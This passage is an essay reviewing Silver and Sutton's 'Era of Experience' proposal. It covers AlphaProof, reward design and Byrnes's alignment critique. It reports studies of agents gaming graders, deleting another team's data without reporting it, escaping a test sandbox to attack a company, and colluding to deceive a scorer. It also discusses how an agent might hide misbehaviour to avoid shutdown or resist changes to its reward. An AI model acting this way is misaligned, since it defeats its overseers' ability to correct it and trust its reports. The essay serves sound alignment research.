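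### Three eras, and what the field lost

Silver and Sutton divide recent AI history into three eras. In the era of simulation, agents mastered Go, poker, StarCraft and similar tasks by practising in a simulator with a clear reward. These methods seemed able to improve without limit as networks grew and agents practised longer, but they never extended to open-ended problems with many vague goals.

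The era of human data solved that problem of breadth. A single language model could write poetry, work through physics exercises and summarise legal documents, so most of the field gave up the older methods. Silver and Sutton think the field lost something valuable in doing so, because agents could no longer discover knowledge for themselves. AlphaZero had found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play, but a model trained to imitate people had no comparable way to discover them.

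"Welcome to the Era of Experience" also explains how the field came to neglect the tools of reinforcement learning. Human raters replaced value functions. Training on large amounts of text already steered models toward plausible actions, so exploration seemed less important. Reasoning in human terms reduced the need for world models and options.

The era of experience is supposed to combine the breadth of language models with AlphaZero's power of discovery. The paper calls the transition "imminent" and says it may already have begun. The abstract of a November 2025 Cambridge talk, *The Era of Experience* (Silver, 2025), calls it "inevitable" and adds the example of DiscoRL, a system that discovered RL algorithms better than any that people had designed. The three premises don't make the transition inevitable, since people could decide against it or find that it costs too much.

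### Four features of the new agents

Silver and Sutton want agents whose experience continues for months or years. Most language models in the era of human data dealt with short episodes, in which a user asked a question, the model answered, and little or nothing carried over to the next conversation. For example, Silver and Sutton describe a health agent that follows a user's sleep, activity and diet through wearable devices and adjusts its advice as long-term trends appear. A long stream of experience lets an agent learn that something unpleasant now can be beneficial later. If a harder exercise plan leaves the user tired this week but fitter in the spring, an agent judged only on this week's conversation will never recommend it.

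This demand is milder than it sounds. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton count adaptation "by any means" as learning, including adaptation through the context while the weights stay fixed. Javed does not count that as learning. Under Silver and Sutton's definition, a frozen model that keeps good notes could already be learning from experience.

**Actions and observations in the world.** Older models received text from a user and sent text back. Silver and Sutton point out that no animal lives this way, since animals communicate through the same senses and muscles they use for everything else. They imagine a scientific agent that monitors environmental sensors, operates a telescope remotely and controls a robotic arm in a laboratory. When they wrote, coding systems were already running their own code and receiving the results, and prototype agents were using computers through the same screens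 and menus as people.

**Grounded rewards.** A grounded reward comes from what actually happens, such as an exam result, a heart rate or the strength of a new material. When developers train a model on human ratings instead, an expert may judge a proposed recipe or treatment before anyone has tried it, which Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement. In their simplest example, the grounded reward for a cake recipe comes from someone who has eaten the cake and can report whether it was tasty.

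"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that human prejudgement limits how well an agent can perform, because the agent gets no credit for a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. For example, if Tesauro had rewarded TD-Gammon according to backgammon experts' opinions of each move, the program would have learned slotting from them instead of showing them that slotting was a mistake.

The ceiling set by human prejudgement is higher than it may seem, because people can often recognise work that they couldn't have produced. Many readers who could never write a great novel can tell when they are reading one. Prejudgement prevents progress only when competent judges think a good idea is bad. That is rare in everyday work, but common enough in science for Silver and Sutton's point to matter. A separate problem is whether a measured signal such as heart rate can stand for what a person wants.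 Silver and Sutton propose letting users guide the choice of signals.

Silver and Sutton argue that an agent's planning need not follow human reasoning. They object that models taught to reason step by step by imitating human chains of thought may also copy our errors. A system trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these views by testing ideas against the world. Without such tests, Silver and Sutton write, even a sophisticated agent becomes an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

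"Welcome to the Era of Experience" suggests giving the agent a world model. A health assistant, for example, could predict how a local gym or a health podcast would affect the user's heart rate and sleep before recommending either.

The history supports the need for evidence more strongly than the need for an agent that collects its own. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, mostly from observations the astronomer Tycho Brahe had already made. A purely predictive system could also learn about the world from records collected by others.

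Silver and Sutton also think that human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and that a system could learn a better one. They say AlphaProof, for example, proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. It still writes its proofs in a language that people designed.

### AlphaProof

That language, Lean, lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lean makes mathematics resemble a board game. The position is the list of goals still to be proved, each move is a proof step called a tactic, and the player wins when no goals are left.

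Suppose the goal is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One tactic rewrites the expression as n(n + 1), and another splits the goal into two, for even n and odd n. The product is even in the first case because n is even, and in the second because n + 1 is even. With both goals proved, Lean accepts the proof. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects it, however convincing it looks.

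AlphaProof combines a language model that has already been through pretraining with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), training worked like this:

1. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean.
2. AlphaProof searched through possible proof steps, trying to prove or disprove each statement.
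3. Lean checked the results.
4. The training algorithm used every verified proof to strengthen the language model, which could then attempt harder problems.

Silver and Sutton report that the program started with about 100,000 formal proofs, which mathematicians had built up over many years, and then generated about 100 million more, roughly a thousand times as many.

DeepMind published its methods in *Nature* in November 2025. A press release on the paper, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), puts the number of translated statements at 80 million. If these came from the million original problems, each had about 80 formal versions. Many must have been inaccurate, but that does little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that the program can practise proving or disproving.

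The test was the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, which has six problems worth seven points each. People translated the problems into Lean by hand because these translations had to preserve the exact meaning. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest of the six, which only five contestants had solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither program solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging.

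The two programs together scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while students had two sessions of four and a half hours. It kept training during that time by generating variations of the contest problem, proving them, and learning from the proofs until it could solve the original. This is probably the best illustration of the premise that an agent's data can improve along with the agent, because the program made its own exercises at the level it needed.

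AlphaProof depended on people more than the ratio of a thousand to one suggests, because that ratio leaves out the human text the language model was trained on and the million problems that people had written. Among the outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), Teodoro Calonge noted that the researchers had built on pretrained models, and Ramón López de Mántaras mentioned the expertise needed to formalise problems and the enormous computing power. So AlphaProof resembles AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, more than AlphaGo Zero. It is strong evidence that experience can take a system far beyond its human examples, but no evidence that a system can do without them.

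In July 2024 Silver told reporters that such systems were not yet proving open research problems, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024). In November 2025 López de Mántaras still saw no sign that AI would extend these abilities to advanced research in the short or medium term. Six months later, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) described a DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, that had begun to do so. A Gemini model writes proofs, Lean checks them and AlphaProof helps with the gaps. The system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, including two that had been open for 56 years. Each solution cost a few hundred dollars.

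The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. A basic version, with only the Gemini model and feedback from Lean, also solved all nine problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones. AlphaProof alone solved none, so a general model first trained on human text did better than the specialist trained mainly on its own proofs.

Supporters of Silver and Sutton can still claim part of this result. The Gemini model tried a step, received Lean's error message and tried again, which counts as learning from experience under the paper's broad footnote. But the comparison does undermine the idea that the specialist's 100 million proofs were essential. The checker looks more important. When the system failed, it often put the whole difficulty of a problem into a supporting claim that it left unproved, even after the researchers had told it not to. It also cited nonexistent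 theorems as established. Lean caught all of these errors, which a hurried human reader might have missed.

Even Lean can't verify that a formal statement matches what people meant. For two of the Erdős problems, the system found proofs using one meaning of "density", but the questions required others. The team clarified the statements and the system solved them again. Experts also had to confirm that each of the nine formal statements matched the original problem.

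### From theorems to patients and profits

Silver and Sutton extend their argument from mathematics to health, education and materials science by pointing out that the world is full of measurable signals, such as profit, sales, hunger, error rates and exam results. But AlphaProof's checker was always correct and needed little time or computing, and a failed proof hurt nobody. A signal from the real world may have none of these advantages.

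Experience can be much slower to gather in medicine than in mathematics, where AlphaProof generated 100 million proofs. Suppose one treatment cures 60% of patients and another cures 50%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs nearly 400 patients on each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If it takes a year to know whether a patient is cured, this fairly simple comparison takes about 800 people and at least a year.

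Physicists face the same difficulty with their equipment. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a panel discussion with Silver in Heidelberg. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, who works at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, said an RL system might learn to control the magnets that steer the protons, but a mistake would melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer, another particle physicist, expected RL to work well where experiments are fast and almost free, but pointed out that every physical experiment takes time and money. Silver agreed that RL isn't always suitable, and recommended it where an agent can learn from small mistakes to avoid big ones.

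Simulation can remove the danger and the delay, but other problems remain. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) built three simulated clinical tasks in which a computer could check every outcome exactly. An agent had to decide which questions to ask about a patient, when to stop asking and what to do. Each question carried a penalty. When the researchers rewarded only the final result, the average reward often rose, but the agents tended to decide too early and fail on rare, dangerous cases. In one simulated case of severe abdominal pain, the best possible strategy gathered four findings before emergency treatment, but the trained agent gathered only one before making its decision.

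The careful strategy was the best one under this reward, so the reward was not at fault. Training had settled on a shortcut that worked for common cases. When the researchers also gave credit for questions that reduced uncertainty, the agent did better in the diagnostic task. That partly supports Silver and Sutton, who want to bring back methods for judging progress before the final outcome. The evidence is limited, though, because the diagnostic test set contained only two high-risk cases.

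Researchers often can't measure the outcome they need for real patients. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, trained a small language model using the records of 950 patients. A record shows what happened after the treatment the patient received, but nobody knows what another treatment would have done. The researchers therefore had a second model compare the agent's work with the doctors' documented decisions. The second model gave up to five points each for gathering information, choosing a treatment and reasoning. The reward was the total divided by 15, minus any penalties for technical errors.

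The trained model scored about 19% higher than GPT-5.2, a much larger general model. But if an agent found a better treatment than the doctor's, and got full marks for information and reasoning but only one point for the treatment, its reward would be 11/15, or about 0.73. Copying the doctor's choice would earn 1. This is the ceiling that Silver and Sutton warn about, in a field where they expect learning from experience to do especially well.

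Finance has similar problems. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) deals with agents that search financial documents, where only a specialist can tell whether the agent has rephrased a query well. Specialists don't have time to judge every attempt, so the method turns a small, fixed amount of their judgement into a reward that a program can apply many times. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that developers often have to reward the steps an agent takes instead of waiting for the result, because medical results arrive late and have many causes, investments take time to pay off, and laboratory tests are expensive. Someone must then decide in advance which steps are good, so the reward again depends on human prejudgement.

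Companies can share profit as a grounded reward and still differ in how much they can learn from it by trial and error. An online shop can show two versions of a page to thousands of visitors and compare sales by the evening, which is close to the conditions that RL needs. A company that buys a competitor gets one result, years later, and can't see what would have happened without the purchase, so it can't learn much this way.

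AlphaProof therefore supports Silver and Sutton's claim best in fields where tests are reliable, easy to run and harmless, which include much of programming and some engineering. Elsewhere it shows what experience could do if agents could get enough of it. A good world model might reduce the number of real trials an agent needs. Silver and Sutton concede that a new drug will still need trials that can't be finished overnight. They expect this to slow AI's self-improvement, which they count as a possible safety benefit. Slow trials are also a reason to doubt their prediction that agents will discover drugs and materials "at an unprecedented pace".

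### How much of experience can come from people

People still have a role in Silver and Sutton's proposal. "Experience and human data are not exact opposites", they write in another footnote. A dog learns entirely from experience, but much of that experience is with humans. Similarly, a user is part of the agent's environment, and their report of how tired they feel after exercising, or how bad a headache is, can serve as a grounded reward.

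"Welcome to the Era of Experience" also leaves room for human data at the start. AlphaProof began with human proofs, and the paper says only that learning "predominantly" from experience will produce superhuman abilities. A company that trained a model on the whole internet and then let it learn from a much larger amount of its own activity would be following the paper's advice. This position is more modest than Sutton's remarks about language models often suggest, and easier to accept.

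It also makes the boundary harder to draw. A five-star rating for a recipe is experience if the user cooked and ate the dish, but prejudgement if they only read the recipe. A company that collects ratings from millions of users will receive both kinds, and it can't tell them apart unless it knows who cooked the dish.

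## 2025 and 2026: can an experience-driven agent's rewards be kept in line with human wishes?

A step count is easy to measure, but hardly anyone wants a high one for its own sake. People want to be fit, and a high step count usually goes along with that. An agent that learns from measured signals will pursue whatever the signals record, so someone has to keep the signals close to what the user wants. Silver and Sutton sketch one way to do this and say others may be possible.

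### A reward that the user can adjust

In their scheme, a neural network takes in everything that passes between the agent, the user and the rest of the environment, and outputs the reward as a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might return their exam results. The user also reports from time to time how satisfied they are, and those reports change which signals the network uses and how much weight it gives each.

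Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, because learning goes on at two levels:

- **Lower level:** the agent looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward from the network as it stands.
- **Upper level:** the training algorithm looks for the network settings that lead to the most satisfied user.

A fitness tracker can record data every minute, while a user might give one rating a week. Silver and Sutton see this difference as an advantage because a small amount of human data can direct a large amount of learning.

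Suppose the network starts with a simple formula:

reward = steps / 1,000 + hours of sleep

On a normal day the user walks 8,000 steps and sleeps 7 hours, which scores 8 + 7 = 15. Suppose the agent controls a household robot, and one night the robot shakes the tracker until it shows 20,000 steps. The user loses two hours of sleep to the noise, so the day scores 20 + 5 = 25. The user is worse off, but the reward is higher, so RL will make the agent shake the tracker more often. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

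The upper level can correct this. When the user wakes up tired, finds the robot holding the tracker and gives the day a terrible rating, the algorithm reduces the weight on steps. If each thousand steps now earns w points instead of 1, the honest day scores 8w + 7 and the dishonest one 20w + 5. The honest day scores higher only if w is below 1/6. A real walk of 8,000 steps is then worth less than 80 minutes of sleep, down from eight hours. The correction stops the cheating, but it also removes most of the agent's reason to get the user walking.

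A better correction would count only the steps taken while the user's pulse is raised. Shaking the tracker would then earn nothing, but the agent could still pay someone else to wear it on a run, and the user would have to notice that too.

Users will sometimes fail to notice. If the robot adds 3,000 steps while the tracker is charging, the day scores 11 + 7 = 18. The user sees a good total, is pleased and gives a high rating. The upper level then reinforces the cheating, because the user's satisfaction depends on the same false reading.

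The user must also remain able to change the reward. If the agent judges its plans by the current formula, it will count a correction that stops the shaking as a loss of 10 points a day, which gives it a reason to hide the robot's activities. No fitness app could plan that far ahead, but Silver and Sutton are describing agents with superhuman abilities.

### The safety claims in the paper

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience will increase some risks. Agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, so such agents need "a high bar of trust and responsibility". Agents that don't learn from human data or think in human terms may also be harder to interpret. But Silver and Sutton believe learning from experience could make AI safer in some other ways.

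One advantage is that such an agent can adapt when a pandemic changes society or its hardware fails, while a fixed system may not register the change. It could also recognise that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. But recognising distress helps only if the agent has a reason to reduce it. A salesman who is good at spotting a customer's doubts may use that skill to close the sale. Silver and Sutton also want the agent to learn to get round malfunctioning hardware, and an off switch might look much like a malfunction to an agent collecting reward.

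They also argue that people can correct a bad reward gradually. Their example is an old thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole planet making them. With an adjustable reward, signs of human concern would change the agent's goal long before that. They compare this to people revising a target that others have learned to game. They add that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

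The comparison works well for mistakes that start small. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls and they begin hanging up early, the manager can change the bonus next month. The staff can't prevent this, and the customers can ring back. Gradual correction is much less reassuring if an agent can do something irreversible before anyone complains, or can stop people from changing its reward.

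The remaining safety benefit is that slow physical experiments may limit how fast AI improves itself. They would slow medicine more than AI research, much of which is programming and gives results within hours or days. A good world model would weaken this limit further.

### Byrnes's objection

Two weeks after the paper came out, Steven Byrnes published a detailed attack on its safety proposal, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), though he accepts most of the rest of the paper. Byrnes has worked full-time for years on how to align RL agents that plan with a learned model, and he agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future AI will be of this type. But he argues that their plan would produce agents indifferent to whether people live or die.

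Byrnes starts with reward hacking. An agent rewarded for the user's steps, sleep and heart rate could score well by forcing the user to exercise, drugging them at night, or attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Silver and Sutton would answer that the user's feedback corrects such behaviour. Byrnes replies that if feedback is part of the reward, the agent can earn more reward by pressuring the user to give good feedback.

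In his reading of the two-level scheme, the upper level chooses among many possible rewards by adjusting the weights on, for example, 100 different signals. He calls these options "a 100-dimensional snake pit" because choosing cleverly among them doesn't help if every one would lead a very capable agent to do something terrible.

Even if the reward were right, an agent could still act wrongly, because it plans using its value function, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses an addictive drug. The drug would trigger a very high reward in the brain, but the person refuses it because of learned values, and some addicts even take medicine that blocks the pleasure. We admire this in people, but a programmer would not want an agent to reject the reward it was given and edit it to suit itself. The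 reward corrects the value function only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the action was to copy itself to another computer.

Byrnes argues that RL systems work as well as they do because programmers watch what an agent does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. In one well-known case, an agent playing a boat-racing game found that it could score by spinning in circles without finishing the course. Its programmers could simply change the game or the scoring. Byrnes expects this method to keep producing impressive and profitable systems until an agent can plan well enough to take its programmers' interference into account. Such an agent might hide its misbehaviour to avoid being switched off.

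This is the most important part of his critique because it implies that a long record of successful corrections would be weak evidence that the final one would succeed. It also makes the critique hard to test in advance.

Byrnes's claim that *every* available reward is dangerous is less well supported. He gives examples and invites his opponents to write down a reward so that he can find the loophole, but this doesn't prove the claim. His worst examples also require an agent with a lot of power. A fitness assistant that can only send messages might lie to its user, but it can't force anyone to exercise.

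An obvious way to limit the danger is to reward the agent only for near-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. Byrnes thinks this might work but would prevent long-term planning. The health agent would no longer recommend a hard exercise plan in winter to improve the user's fitness in spring. Some of Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind have studied one such restriction, MONA. As Byrnes points out, they treat effective long-term strategies that humans can't understand as a hazard, while Silver and Sutton treat them as the goal.

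### Replies to the critique

Sutton and Byrnes exchanged posts about the essay on X the day after it appeared. Sutton had already answered such worries in general terms in a talk that Byrnes quotes. He said these AIs "don't even exist yet" and asked whether the threat was a property of them or something that people project onto strangers. Byrnes finds this inconsistent, because Sutton readily reasons from future agents' algorithms to predict what they will be able to do. Byrnes is right that if we can predict superhuman abilities from the algorithms, we should be able to infer something about motives too.

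A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum's copy of the essay raised a more promising objection, that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable systems. An agent that shakes fitness trackers is a bad coach, so nobody will pay for it. If so, the market would produce many of the tools needed for safety. Another reader replied that developers would patch the problem in every case they tested, but it would reappear in more extreme ones. Both could be right, because customers can only reject an agent for cheating that they notice.

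In another comment, a reader questioned whether agents trained by RL pursue reward at all. Training might instead give them a collection of habits and aversions, as it seems to have done with people, many of whom would refuse a drug that made them feel they had solved a great mathematical problem. Byrnes replied that his argument doesn't depend on this, because an agent that is callous out of habit is as dangerous as one that calculates its reward. That is true, but the habits might also be harmless, and he has to explain why they wouldn't be.

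Byrnes argues that most people are kind partly because evolution gave them social drives that make other people's approval and welfare feel good, and that language models behave fairly kindly because they learned to continue text that people wrote. An agent trained from experience alone would, in his view, have neither source of kindness. It would learn what upsets people the way a hunter learns what frightens deer. Byrnes thinks there is probably a reward that would make an agent care about people, and he is trying to work out how the human brain does it, but he says nobody has a workable plan yet.

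Silver has gone further than Sutton in acknowledging the danger. Byrnes notes that Silver has endorsed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On Google DeepMind's podcast, Silver suggested giving an agent the overall goal of supporting human well-being and letting it read people's signals of distress and happiness. If the agent began to make too many paperclips, it would see people's distress and change its mix of goals. He added, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers", and said an enormous amount of research was still needed. Byrnes's objection to feedback applies here too, because an agent can suppress the signs of distress without relieving the distress itself.

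Silver made those remarks before he founded Ineffable Intelligence, and the company's plan is more radical than the paper's. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin of Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, describe a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining and no human data, but they don't mention safety. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company was worth $5 billion by September 2026. Silver and Sutton's proposal needs some human data in the form of user feedback, so a company that wants to use it must at some point train the agent on people's reactions. It could wait until the agent has learned most of what it knows, but Byrnes's argument implies that this would be the worst time to start.

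### How often today's agents cheat

Researchers can measure reward hacking in language-model agents, though not yet in a superlearner. Most of these agents have had a good deal of RL after pretraining.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test, run on 20 models, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

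The table gives some of the scores that Gray Swan and Faisal report.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
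| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With so few scenarios, small differences between models may be due to chance. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may not cheat less than Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, and Google's own models are spread across most of that gap. Developers can evidently do a lot to reduce reward hacking in models of this kind. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

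In April 2025, in the comments under his essay, Byrnes predicted that the big companies would fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model "in the very near future", without any new ideas. It took longer than that. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from cybersecurity tests in which a model looks for a hidden piece of text and must stay within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. These tests differ too much from December's to show a trend, but December's best scores suggest that Byrnes was right about today's models. He doesn't expect the same fixes to work on agents shaped almost entirely by RL.

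When AISI asked models about their cheating, they did not consistently admit to trying to cheat, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Either way, a two-level scheme that relied on the agent's own reports would miss much of the cheating it was supposed to correct.

Outside checks have problems too. Efroni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot reward hacking, and that both can be unreliable. They plant loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes, but it could miss loopholes that an agent discovers for itself, and a very inventive agent would find more of those.

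The harm can also spread beyond the test. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

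Agents increasingly work in groups and build on each other's work, so a loophole found by one can spread to the rest. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked together on 71 mathematics problems. They solved 37 correctly in about an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the trick had spread through the group's shared library, and the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant to use it at first but did so under competitive pressure.

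*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments designed to find out what made the trick spread, which a single case can't show. The experiments used 20,111 agents, each a single session of a language model, and about 80% of them ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Every agent got a programming problem with a faulty test. For example, a program might have to add up a list of numbers, while the test requires 1 + 2 + 3 to equal 7. A correct program fails that test, so the only way to pass is to cheat, perhaps by adding a line that returns 7 for that list. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task as specified.

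Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams whose members could read each other's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before there were any submissions to read. Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were given the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record with the label "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated as well, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The results on correction matter most for Silver and Sutton's proposal:

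- A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%.
- An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.
- A warning from an honest teammate held cheating to 20% if the cheat had no label, but to only 82% if the system had already accepted it.

Correction after the fact therefore helped, but agents still cheated a lot. One reason may be that they saw a method that worked in the record, however it was labeled. Vaid also thinks that the "accepted" label acted as permission, and agents often gave it as their reason. The models' weights never changed, so they picked up the cheating entirely from the context. That counts as learning from experience under Silver and Sutton's broad definition.

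Agents did not always keep cheating on later problems. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated, only slightly more than the 32%. Vaid also ran networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

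Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat accepted. But every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, and Gray Swan's 4.1% suggests that the model's record is not perfect elsewhere.

### From language models to agents without human data

An agent trained from experience alone has the same basic incentive. Whenever a measured reward differs from what people want, an agent can gain by exploiting the difference, and the boat that spun in circles did so without having read any human text. An agent that explores well will also find more loopholes, because the search that finds a new strategy in Go also finds tricks like the paint shaker. We can learn little about this danger from famous game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero, because it was rewarded for winning, which was exactly what its developers wanted.

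The spread of cheating among teammates may be less relevant to an agent that hasn't learned from human writing. Vaid connects it to people's tendency to follow what a group seems to tolerate, which language models could have absorbed from the text they learned from. An agent without that background would not have learned to respect an "accepted" label, though it could still copy a teammate's trick because the trick earned reward.

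Learning to cheat can also lead to more general misbehaviour. Anthropic found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during RL went on to misbehave in unrelated situations, as Golechha, Black and Bloom explain in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. A passage from Anthropic's study, quoted in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), suggests that the models had learned from human text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so learning to cheat made them behave badly in general. Saying in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable seemed to break this association. An agent trained without human data would not have the association, so it might be safer in this respect.

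But the same agent would lack what made Claude Opus 5.5 report the faulty test. To do that, a model must understand a rule written in English, see what its writers wanted, and put that above a passing score. Training on human text supplies most of the understanding. Byrnes makes a similar point in *Foom & Doom 2*, a follow-up essay from June 2025. He expects reward hacking to return as a serious problem because programmers write RL rewards in code, which can't express "do what we meant". A developer could instead let a language model judge the agent's behaviour. That would make the reward harder to game, but would also bring back the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to escape.

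Today's low cheating rates are less reassuring for an agent that never stops learning. Gray Swan and Vaid tested models with frozen weights, so a model that cheats in 1% of runs will go on cheating at about that rate under the same conditions. If the agent is still learning, the rate can rise, because each time it shakes the tracker and scores 25 instead of 15, the training algorithm makes shaking more likely, unless someone notices and changes the reward first. Testers would have to keep measuring such an agent for as long as it was in use.

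## September 2025 to December 2026: is learning from human text a dead end?

Sutton thinks AI will have to leave human text behind, however much it helps models understand what people want. Patel's headline for his September 2025 interview with Sutton was that Sutton considers language models a dead end. They spent much of the interview disagreeing about whether a language model is even a good place to start.

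### What a language model predicts

Sutton questioned whether a language model has a world model at all. He argued that it mimics people, who do have models of the world, and that it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

He added that such a model is never really surprised. Suppose an assistant tells a user that a shop opens at nine, and the user replies at 9:30 that the door is locked. The assistant will apologise, but its weights are frozen, so it will tell the next user the same thing. Patel objected that a model can sensibly predict what a user is likely to say next if asked. Sutton answered that this is only a response to a question. In his view, a system has a prediction in the full sense only if the system changes when the prediction turns out wrong.

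Sutton also objected that nothing in a conversation determines which reply is right. In RL, the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can check its beliefs. He argued that without such a check, human text can't even count as prior knowledge, since prior knowledge is a first guess at some truth.

Sutton is right about models after release. During pretraining, though, surprise does change the model, and the correction is larger the less probability the model gave to the actual next token. Sutton's answer is that the next token is what the model should say, not something the world does in response. That describes a great deal of text, but some text records events. The entries in a weather log depend on the weather as much as on the person who wrote them, and when a web page shows a program followed by its output, the model can predict the output well only by working out what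 the computer will do. So a model can learn about the world from text, although it can't choose which events it reads about.

### Text as a starting point

Patel granted much of this. His main point was that a model trained on text solves some hard problems some of the time, which gives RL something to reinforce. Sutton accepted that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be harmful, but said in practice it always had been. He speculated that researchers become attached to the human-knowledge approach, and then lose to people whose methods make better use of computation.

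Go is an awkward example for him, because building AlphaGo Master from human games did not keep the researchers from publishing AlphaGo Zero within the year.

A week after the interview came out, Patel (2025) replied at more length in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He borrowed a comparison between pretraining data and fossil fuel from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Patel argued that fossil fuel is limited but was a necessary step between the water wheels of 1800 and solar panels. He expected language models to reach human-level AI first, and later systems that learn from scratch to surpass everything before them. His disagreement with Sutton is therefore mostly about the order of events.

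Patel also argued that imitation is a kind of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token. The model guesses the token, and its reward depends on how good the guess was. The mathematics partly supports him. If the model gives the right token probability p, an agent that earned 1 for each correct guess would have an expected reward of p. Pretraining maximises log p, which rises whenever p does. But the agent would learn only whether its guess was right. If p is 0.01, it would need about 100 guesses to earn its first reward, whereas in pretraining the model is given the right token straight away. This makes pretraining very efficient, but Sutton won't call it experience because somebody has to supply the right answer, which doesn't happen in ordinary life.

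### Children, squirrels and zebras

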